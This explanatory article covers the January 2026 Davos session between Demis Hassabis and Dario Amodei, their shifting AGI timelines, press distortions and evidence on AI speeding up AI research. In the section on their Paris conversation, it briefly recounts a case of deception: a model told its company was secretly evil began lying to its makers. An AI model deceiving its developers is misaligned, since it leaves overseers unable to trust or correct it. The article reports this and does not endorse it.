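# Hassabis and Amodei on AGI timelines, risks and a slowdown at Davos, January 2026

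## What was the Davos session, and who took part?

"The Day After AGI" was a public conversation between Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. It took place on 20 January 2026 in Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum gathers political and business leaders each January. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive abilities, and both companies were trying to build it. The two men discussed how soon it might arrive, what could go wrong and whether development should slow down. By December 2026, Hassabis had shortened his estimate and Amodei had publicly called for a slower pace.

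Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), which includes a summary and a transcript, lists the conversation for 20 January, from 12:30 to 13:00, though some accounts date it to 21 or 22 January. The World Economic Forum streamed it live and released it some weeks later as an episode of its podcast, Radio Davos. Speech-recognition software produced the Forum's transcript, which has small errors such as "Darren" for "Dario" and "36 sections" for "36 seconds".

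Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that AI dominated many of that week's discussions in Davos, and that the well-known researchers there disagreed about how near human-level AI was. When the host of the World Economic Forum's podcast asked Mirek Dušek, a colleague at the Forum, for his Davos moment of the year, Dušek named the exchange between Hassabis and Amodei.

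### The speakers and their companies

Hassabis has a background in neuroscience and has worked on AI for more than twenty years. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought the company in 2014, according to Gizmodo. DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's leading players of the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on AlphaFold. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AI to discover drugs.

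When he spoke at Davos, Hassabis was in charge of Google's AI models, a post he no longer holds. On 5 August 2026 he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to run Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture".

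Amodei worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he and six others, including his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Daniela is now the company's president. Anthropic sells the Claude family of AI models and has presented itself from the start as concerned with safety. Its legal form partly reflects this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Trustees with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, but the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters once the company lists.

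The two companies are rivals, but they also do business with each other. Citing press accounts of the draft prospectus, Dina (2026) reported in *We must pay Google the difference* that by September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend $111.1 billion on computing from Google over seven to ten years. Anthropic also receives nearly half its revenue through three cloud marketplaces, one of which is Google's. Hassabis and Amodei have known each other for years, so their friendliness on stage was probably sincere, but neither was a disinterested judge of the other's prospects or his own.

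### Frontier models, AGI and "powerful AI"

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier within months without changing. In January 2026 most frontier models were large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Google's Gemini 3 was one, and Anthropic and OpenAI had others.

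AGI has no agreed definition, and the two speakers did not use quite the same one. At an earlier event in Paris, Hassabis defined it as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", because the human mind is the only general intelligence we know of (transcript in Gee, 2026, *Letters #314/315*). He included the highest human creativity, so an AGI should be able to arrive at general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, or invent a game as beautiful as Go, whereas AlphaGo only played Go well. At Davos he added that his definition also includes working robotics.

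Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In Paris he described a model that performs at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields and can do anything a person can do remotely, including tasks that last for months. Because this covers only remote tasks, a system without a body could meet the description, but it would still fall short of AGI as Hassabis defined it at Davos. The two men's forecasts may therefore differ partly because they were forecasting different things, although both spoke on stage as if they meant the same thing.

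Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, gave a more modest definition when he introduced the podcast. The Forum's council on AGI has a working definition of AGI as a system that can do tasks requiring human-like cognition in a range of digital settings. Larsen thought some systems already met this definition to some extent, but lacked the "general" part because they couldn't move from one kind of task to another as easily as a person does.

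Larsen's introduction is less reliable on "closing the loop", another phrase that recurs throughout the session. Amodei and Hassabis used it to mean AI doing the coding and research that produce the next, better AI, with no human needed. This is narrower and more consequential than Larsen's explanation, in which an AI acts, observes the results and adjusts what it does next, which is a fair description of an AI agent.

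Larsen described AI's abilities that winter as "jagged". Models could draw on a far wider range of information than any person, yet they could lose track of what a user had told them five minutes earlier. They were strongest at programming. Amodei said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code and only edited the model's output, and Hassabis said that AI was also helping with coding and some research at his company. Agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with some independence, existed but broke easily. Larsen gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users could let into their email and calendar. It was the first such assistant he found useful, but he also found it brittle and said he would not trust it with his own data because that access gives hackers a way in. Robots had not yet had what Hassabis called their "breakout moment".

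### The Paris conversation

Minton Beddoes introduced the Davos session as a sequel to her interview with Hassabis and Amodei in Paris in February 2025, during the week of an international AI summit there. She had compared the Paris event to having the Beatles and the Rolling Stones on one stage. The two men had not appeared on stage together since.

Much of the Paris conversation, in Gee's transcript, was about who should govern the technology. Amodei called the summit's declaration a missed opportunity. He asked his listeners to imagine a new country of ten million people, each smarter than anyone alive, and said governments should be asking what those people intended to do. Hassabis wanted a "CERN for AGI", an international collaboration on the last steps to AGI, modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, and a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. At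 Davos a year later, Minton Beddoes told them the CERN idea was "a million years" from the real world.

She also asked in Paris whether they feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Hassabis said he worried about such scenarios all the time. Amodei said that almost every decision felt balanced on the edge of a knife, because building too slowly could let authoritarian states win and building too fast could bring on the dangers he and Hassabis had described. He gave the example of a model that Anthropic had trained to have good values. When told, as an exercise, that the company was secretly evil, the model started lying to its makers. Amodei thought that persuading the world of the danger would take evidence perhaps ten times stronger, and that such evidence might not exist.

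### The half hour in Davos

Minton Beddoes admitted at the start that the title was slightly premature. She began with timelines, the estimates of when AGI or powerful AI will arrive. She reminded each man of his Paris forecast and asked whether he stood by it. Both broadly did. Amodei expected it within a few years at most, and Hassabis gave even odds by the end of the decade. She then asked about competition between the companies, and next about the self-improvement loop. She regarded the loop as the crux of whether the first company to reach AGI would take everything or followers could catch up, as they do with normal technologies. Hassabis answered that AI was definitely not a normal technology, but that nobody yet knew whether the loop would fully close.

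Amodei then previewed an essay about the dangers of AI, which he had written on holiday and not yet published. Minton Beddoes took the rest of her topics from his list of dangers. She began with jobs, observing that economists had so far found no discernible effect of AI on employment. She asked Hassabis whether governments were preparing and whether the public might turn against AI. In answering the second question, he also discussed the rivalry between the United States and China and said he would prefer a slightly slower pace. Amodei then said, without being asked, that he preferred Hassabis's timelines to his own. Minton Beddoes and Amodei next discussed American sales of AI chips to China, and the conversation then turned to keeping control of models that had proved capable of deception. Asked whether he had become more hopeful or more worried, Hassabis said that he had seen both the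 benefits and the risks from the beginning.

With two minutes left, a co-founder of Starcloud, which is building data centres in space, asked the only audience question. The questioner thought the best argument for expecting AI to destroy humanity was the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other intelligent life in the galaxy. Hassabis disagreed. Minton Beddoes closed by asking what would have changed by the time the three met again. Amodei named "AI systems building AI systems" as the thing to watch. Hassabis agreed, and added some lines of research that might be needed if self-improvement alone was not enough.

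Minton Beddoes often asked only one guest about a subject, and the half-hour session left little time for the other to comment. Summaries of the session tend not to show this. Digital Watch, for example, reported that both leaders advocated restricting chip sales to China. In the transcripts, only Amodei does so. Hassabis called for international cooperation and minimum safety standards but expressed no view on chips.

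### Competition and revenue

On competition, Minton Beddoes recalled that a year earlier people had been talking about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry, and Google DeepMind had seemed to lag behind OpenAI. Since then, OpenAI had declared a "code red", an internal call to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Hassabis said he had always been confident that Google would return to the top because it had the "deepest and broadest" bench of researchers. He said the work had been to bring them together and restore the intensity of a startup. As evidence, he pointed to Gemini 3 and the Gemini app's growing market share.

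She asked Amodei about Anthropic's ability to survive. Google can pay for AI research out of its other businesses, whereas Anthropic depends on investors and customers, and she cited a growing concern that independent developers would run out of money before the revenue came. Amodei replied that a model's capability grows exponentially with computing power, and that revenue grows exponentially with capability. He said Anthropic's revenue had gone from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $10 billion in 2025. He did not know whether this growth would continue and said "it would be crazy if it did".

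Amodei's figures seem to be run rates, which project current revenue over a full year, typically by multiplying the latest month by twelve (Willison, 2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives run rates of $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion that December and $9 billion at the end of 2025, which closely match his figures. Fortune (2025) had reported in December that the company was heading for nearly $10 billion. Anthropic's actual revenue in 2025 was lower, at nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times that of 2024, according to the Reuters report that Dina cites. The gap is about what one would expect, because if a company's sales grow tenfold in a year at a steady rate, its revenue for that year is only about 40% of its closing run rate.

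Anthropic's revenue kept growing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 13.5 times as much as in the same months of 2025. Its operating loss narrowed to $693 million, and its operations generated cash for the first time. This largely answers Minton Beddoes, though perhaps not completely. According to Dina, Anthropic also expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and about 80% of that is for commitments it either cannot cancel or must pay for regardless of usage. To meet them, it needs revenue to keep growing for some time. The sales figures also don't establish Amodei's explanation for them, because he offered no measure of capability to compare with revenue.

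Amodei finished with a compliment to Hassabis, saying that Google's research arm and Anthropic were both led by researchers who had hard scientific problems "as a North Star". He said such companies were the ones that would succeed. Hassabis agreed, replying "Very much, yes" in Gee's transcript. Minton Beddoes said she would resist asking what would happen to companies not led by researchers, since Amodei would not answer. Neither man named OpenAI, but she had just mentioned it twice, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a startup investor.

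The labs' relative standing changed after January. By August, Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its original June target, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Google had also lost several senior researchers, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold and had left for Anthropic.

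## When did each man expect AGI?

At Davos, Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything within one to two years, or a little longer. Hassabis kept to his estimate of roughly a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Each man also gave other figures during the half-hour discussion, and the figures are not all consistent. Press reports often left out the hedges that came with them.

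### Amodei's figures at Davos

Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether he stood by his Paris forecast of Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied that exact timing is always hard to know, but "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off". This is softer than the original forecast, because it would still be about right if such a model arrived in 2028.

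He separately predicted that AI might be "six to 12 months away" from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end, though he prefaced this with "I think, I don't know". That would be between July 2026 and January 2027.

Doing an engineer's job "end to end" is very different from writing all of the code, as Amodei explained in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay he previewed on stage and published six days later. Engineers also test software, deal with the environments it runs in, manage cloud computing and keep revising products. The distinction already mattered at Anthropic, where AI was doing 90% of the programming behind the company's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

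Amodei then said it was "easy to see how this could take a few years" but "very hard for me to see how it could take longer than that". "This" could mean either closing the self-improvement loop, which he had just described, or the arrival of powerful AI, which Minton Beddoes had asked about. The difference probably matters little, because he expected the loop to produce powerful AI. If he had to guess, he said, things would go faster than people imagine.

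Later, while explaining why he expected the effect on jobs to take longer than the technology itself, Amodei said that AI might be "better than humans at everything" within one to two years, "maybe a little longer than that". He repeated the figure without that qualification when he argued against selling chips to China, saying "assume I'm right and it can be done in one to two years". Just before that, he had granted that Hassabis might be right and he himself might be wrong.

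Amodei gave no probability for any of these forecasts on stage. In the essay, he wrote that there was a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few, though it could also be "considerably further out". He also made his upper limit of a few years conditional on AI continuing to improve exponentially, which he called "not certain" but supported by a decade of experience. On stage, he gave the limit without this condition.

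### Hassabis's figures at Davos

At Davos, Minton Beddoes repeated the 50% chance that Hassabis had given in Paris, and Hassabis replied, "I think I'm still on the same kind of timeline." He had been just as imprecise in Paris, where, according to Gee's transcript, he spoke of "maybe a 50% chance in five years", by which he meant roughly 2030.

Hassabis gave his other figure while calling for more work on what happens to society after AGI. He said this work was worth starting now, "even on my timelines of like five to 10 years away", because that was not a lot of time. He repeated the figure that week in an interview at Davos with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He also thought that AI might lack one or two ingredients for AGI, and that a self-improvement loop, if it worked, could speed up progress.

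### How the forecasts had moved since 2024

In October 2024, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it might also take much longer. The essay was about what would follow powerful AI, and he deliberately set timing aside.

Amodei was bolder at Davos in January 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* quoted him as "relatively confident" that models would gradually become better than people at almost everything over the next two or three years. His confidence had grown over the previous three to six months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. But Windows Central also quoted him saying that he didn't know if it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer".

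A few weeks later in Paris, Amodei said "my guess is that we'll get that in 2026 or 2027". Four months earlier, he had treated 2026 as the earliest plausible date. Anthropic's statement on the same summit said "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The 2030 limit is the closest any of these forecasts comes to a firm deadline.

Amodei also told the Paris audience that he would judge his forecast by how much AI raised the productivity of AI development. If the gain reached 50% or 100% by the end of 2025, he would consider the forecast on track. If progress was a lot slower, he would see a substantial chance that Hassabis's view was right, according to Gee's transcript. The deadline had passed by the Davos session, and nobody on stage mentioned the test. Amodei described engineers who no longer wrote code, but he did not say how much more productive they had become.

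Hassabis's estimates grew longer in early 2025. In an interview published in January as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he said that AGI was "probably three to five years away". In February he gave even odds of AGI within five years. By March he expected it in the next five or ten years, as Browne (2025) reported in *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*. All three estimates allow for AGI in about five years, or around 2030, but that is the latest date in the January range and the earliest in the March one.

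Converting the intervals into calendar years makes the changes easier to see.

| Date of forecast | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | |
| January 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | 2028 to 2030 |
| February 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | Even odds by about 2030 |
| March 2025 | | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | 2027 to 2028, "maybe a little longer" | Even odds by the end of the decade; also 2031 to 2036 |

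Between Paris and Davos, Amodei's central date slipped by about half a year, even though he said that he had not been far off. The slip is easy to miss because repeating the same interval at a later time makes the implied date later too. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, as he had said in *Machines of Loving Grace*. But the earlier essay gave a year, 2026, and one to two years from January 2026 is 2027 or 2028. Hassabis's "five to 10 years" also moved ten months later between March 2025 and January 2026.

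Half a year is not much for a forecast this uncertain. None of the dates either man had predicted had passed by Davos, so it would be unfair to call either record up to then a failure.

### Were they forecasting the same thing?

Hassabis gave his fullest definition of AGI in the Davos interview, which Kantrowitz (2026) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. He said an AGI would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, not just solve problems that people had set. It would also have to create a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. He added "physical intelligence", citing the elite athletes in Davos that week as examples. He thought AGI in this sense was five to ten years away.

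Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do all this would count as superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans had done these things. He reserved "superintelligence" for abilities no human brain could have, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. That distinction is reasonable, but no single person has matched Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete, so an AI that met Hassabis's standard for AGI would be more capable than anyone who has ever lived.

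Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and too associated with science fiction and hype. *Machines of Loving Grace* instead defines "powerful AI", a concept at least as ambitious. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It would outperform the most capable humans at anything done through a computer, including operating robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

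So a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. Amodei's requires more speed, more copies and more skill at a computer, while Hassabis's requires physical ability and perhaps a rarer kind of originality.

Robotics probably explains some of the gap between their dates, but not all of it. In Paris, Hassabis did not mention robots, and his examples of relativity and Go were purely intellectual feats. A system smarter than Nobel laureates should manage something comparable. Hassabis already expected AGI several years later than Amodei expected powerful AI, so they must also have disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

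Amodei's wording varied too. In January 2025 he spoke of AI that was better than almost all humans at almost everything, and said that AI better than all humans at everything, "even robotics", would come "eventually". A year later, on stage with Hassabis, he gave one to two years for AI "better than humans at everything". Taken literally, that includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, but he probably meant it as shorthand, since the essay he published six days later repeats his definition, in which the AI has no body, and says "essentially everything" instead. Still, he gave his shortest forecast at Davos with his broadest description, and the two together make a stronger claim than he defended in writing.

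### What the odds imply

Hassabis's 50% can be turned into odds for other periods if one assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it has not arrived already. This is only an illustration, and neither man proposed it. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after five years is (1 − *p*)⁵. Setting this to 0.5 gives a yearly chance of about 13%. The chance of AGI is then:

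- within two years, 1 − 0.5^(2/5), or about 24%
- within five years, 50%
- within ten years, 1 − 0.5², or 75%.

On these assumptions, Hassabis's two figures do not quite match. AGI has a 25% chance of arriving between the fifth and tenth years and a 50% chance of arriving sooner, but someone who says "five to 10 years" usually means that the most likely dates fall in that range. If we instead assume a 50% chance of AGI within seven and a half years, the middle of his range, the chance within five years falls to about 37%.

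The difference between 50% and 37% is small for a guess of this kind, and Hassabis was speaking loosely both times. Different definitions may also explain it. In Paris he gave even odds for a system with human cognitive capabilities, while in the interview with Kantrowitz he gave five to ten years for one that also had physical abilities, which could reasonably take longer. At Davos, though, he used both figures without distinguishing between them.

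The yearly chance of AGI probably changes over time, and it should rise if AI increasingly speeds up AI research. Even odds within five years would then mean less than a 24% chance within two years and more than a 75% chance within ten.

Amodei attached no numbers to his forecasts, so they can't be converted in this way. But the illustration suggests where the two men disagreed. A chance of about one in four could reasonably be called "decent", the word Amodei used for the next one to two years, so they may have roughly agreed about 2027. They disagreed much more about 2030. In its Paris statement, Anthropic called powerful AI "almost certain" by then, while Hassabis thought it as likely as not that AGI would take longer. That difference matters more to governments than whether such AI might arrive next year, because only Hassabis's view leaves them a real possibility of another decade to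 prepare.

### What the press changed

Three days after the session, Kahn reported in *Fortune* that Amodei had told a Davos audience that AI "would replace the work of all software developers within a year". Kahn did not name the event, but the claim closely resembles a more tentative one Amodei made beside Hassabis, that AI might be six to 12 months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do.

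Kahn also reported Amodei as saying that AI would reach Nobel-level research in multiple fields within two years. Speaking with Hassabis, Amodei had said only that his forecast of 2026 or 2027 would not prove far off, and he had added "maybe a little longer" to his estimate of one to two years.

The same article said 50% of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. Amodei's forecast was for about half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, a much smaller number, over one to five years. Some of the confusion may come from transcripts. Minton Beddoes mentioned the forecast twice, and the Forum's transcript includes "entry-level" both times, but Gee's tidier version omits it the second time. In his essay, Amodei wrote that AI would "disrupt" these jobs, which doesn't necessarily mean eliminate them.

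Others had made similar changes to Amodei's earlier forecasts when repeating them. In an article about Sam Altman's predictions, Fortune described Amodei as believing that AI would beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. At Davos in 2025, he had said that he did not know if it would be 2027. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps an online list of such predictions, cites *Machines of Loving Grace* as evidence that Amodei expected "superintelligence" as early as 2026. In that essay, Amodei gave a date for powerful AI and said it could take much longer.

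Errors about Hassabis mostly made him sound more sceptical than he was. Heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported that he expected AGI in five to ten years "at the earliest". He had told Kantrowitz five to ten years without that qualification, and he also gave even odds of AGI by the end of the decade, so he thought it could come sooner.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he was sure large models would be a key component of AGI, and wondered only whether they would be enough on their own. He said he did not share the view of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had left Meta to found his own company, that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Kahn, however, attributed that view to both men. Kahn also quoted Hassabis saying that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI. In the interview, Hassabis used those words about the highest human creativity, the hardest part of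 his definition, just after describing artists who create a completely new genre. In the same answer, he said that AGI meeting his whole definition was five to ten years away.

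## Can AI build better AI without people?

Amodei said his disagreement with Hassabis over dates "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Amodei's short forecast would follow if AI could soon take over the work of building AI, but Hassabis's later dates would look better if that took longer or never quite happened. Amodei called this the thing to watch and said the outcome would determine whether powerful AI was still a few years off or whether people already had "wonders and a great emergency" to face.

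### How the loop works

Amodei's mechanism starts with code. AI researchers do most of their work on computers, writing programs that prepare data, train models and score the results. A model that codes well saves them time even if it contributes no research ideas. A more capable model can also do some of the research. It proposes a change to how models learn, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next. The developer includes the successful changes in its next model, which arrives sooner or turns out better than it otherwise would. Since the new model is also better at code and research, the following round should go faster still.

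The loop of AI building better AI can speed up development long before it runs entirely without people. On stage, Amodei tended to stress this speedup, which his forecast mostly depended on, while Hassabis tended to stress his doubts about whether the loop would fully close.

Automation has gone furthest in coding. By May 2026, AI researchers were increasingly using AI to write code, write tests and check code, according to *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need for it. The longest tasks that models could complete about half the time grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

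There are early examples of the later stages too. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They add that OpenAI left this contribution out of its 81-page document about the models.

An increase in code does not imply an equal increase in research, however. Anthropic's code output had grown eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what this implied. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and all their other work needed code in fixed proportion, then even instant coding would at most double their output, including their output of code. An eightfold rise means that people are also using code more freely, for instance to test ideas they would once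 have skipped. Kwa thought that researchers were plausibly getting more than twice as much done, but acknowledged that others at METR disagreed.

### What could slow it down

Amodei told the Davos audience that AI could not speed up every part of the loop, and he named chips, chip manufacturing and model training time. An AI that thinks of ten times as many experiments as a human team still has to run them on the chips the company owns. More chips have to come from factories, which nobody can build by writing better software.

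Hassabis worried more about checking results. Engineers can run a program and mathematicians can check a proof, so an AI working on either gets a quick and reliable verdict. A chemist may have to make a compound and test it before knowing whether the prediction was right. The robots in his definition of AGI would also put "hardware in the loop", which may limit how fast a system can improve itself. In some of these messier fields, he said, it might take AGI to close the loop in the first place. He could "definitely" see self-improvement working in coding and mathematics, and wondered how far those two alone could go towards solving the natural sciences. (He also suspected that AI still lacked certain abilities, above all the ability to pose new questions.)

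The obstacles Amodei described would slow the process of AI building better AI even if it needed no people, while those Hassabis described could mean it still needs them. AI research falls between mathematics and chemistry in how easily results can be checked. Researchers can test a new training method on a small model within hours or days, but they may not learn whether it also helps a frontier model until after a long, expensive training run.

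### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a job. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* years, so the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 60% of the work on a one-year project ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 years, so it is finished about 2.2 times faster. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the project is finished about 5.3 times faster. The table also includes a case in which AI is a hundred times faster.

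| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

In the first row, making the AI ten times faster hardly helps, because the 40% of the work that people do still takes 0.4 years. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make this point in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, warning that speeding up some tasks a hundredfold could make overall progress only slightly faster. But when the AI is very fast, it matters a great deal whether the loop closes fully or only nearly, because raising the AI's share of the work from 99% to 100% doubles the speed-up in the right-hand column.

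The formula is too crude to forecast with. It treats research as a fixed sequence of jobs, but people change their plans as some jobs get faster. It leaves out chips, which limit how many experiments anyone can run, and the tendency of good ideas to get harder to find, so it is too optimistic. It also holds *p* and *s* constant, although each model in the loop should raise both, which makes it too pessimistic about later rounds. The formula also assumes that AI's work is good. If people have to check all of it, the time they spend checking has to be counted in the slow part.

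### How much has development accelerated?

By September 2026 Amodei had written, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He proposed limits on this process. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in people believing this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan was to automate the building of better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

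The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

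METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

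Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as statistical noise. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The first would mean that the 1.9 is too high. The best models also now get most of the benchmark questions right, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

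Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos was released, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Scores from recent internal models are hard to reconcile with that explanation, and they helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

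A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that it could rule out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

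Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions matter most for judging what might stop the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed the shortage of chips or the length of training runs, both of which Amodei had named at Davos. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

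### How much faster must the researchers be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra tried to calculate what a doubling implies. The argument covers some of what Amdahl's law leaves out. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency with which its software uses that power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve at more than twice its old rate for overall progress to double. If computing power used to supply a third of all progress and software two thirds, software must now supply five thirds of the old total, or 2.5 times as much as before. If the two used to contribute equally, software must improve three times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens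 to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Finding software improvements takes both researchers' labour and chips for their experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress in software depends on the square root of each:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power).

If the supply of chips doesn't change, making software progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times (2² to 3²) as much effective labour. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra therefore suggests that Anthropic's researchers may now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about 12.

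Tenfold here means that each researcher works ten times faster, which Cotra compares to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many employees would help less, because they would get in each other's way. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and chips, and staff are often poor judges of their own productivity, so the agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks. Still, the argument shows how strongly Amodei's brakes limit progress. Making all of the researchers' work ten times faster would make progress ten times faster under Amdahl's law, but only twice as fast on Cotra's assumptions.

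### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause. Speedups from more computing power do not count.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested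 that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

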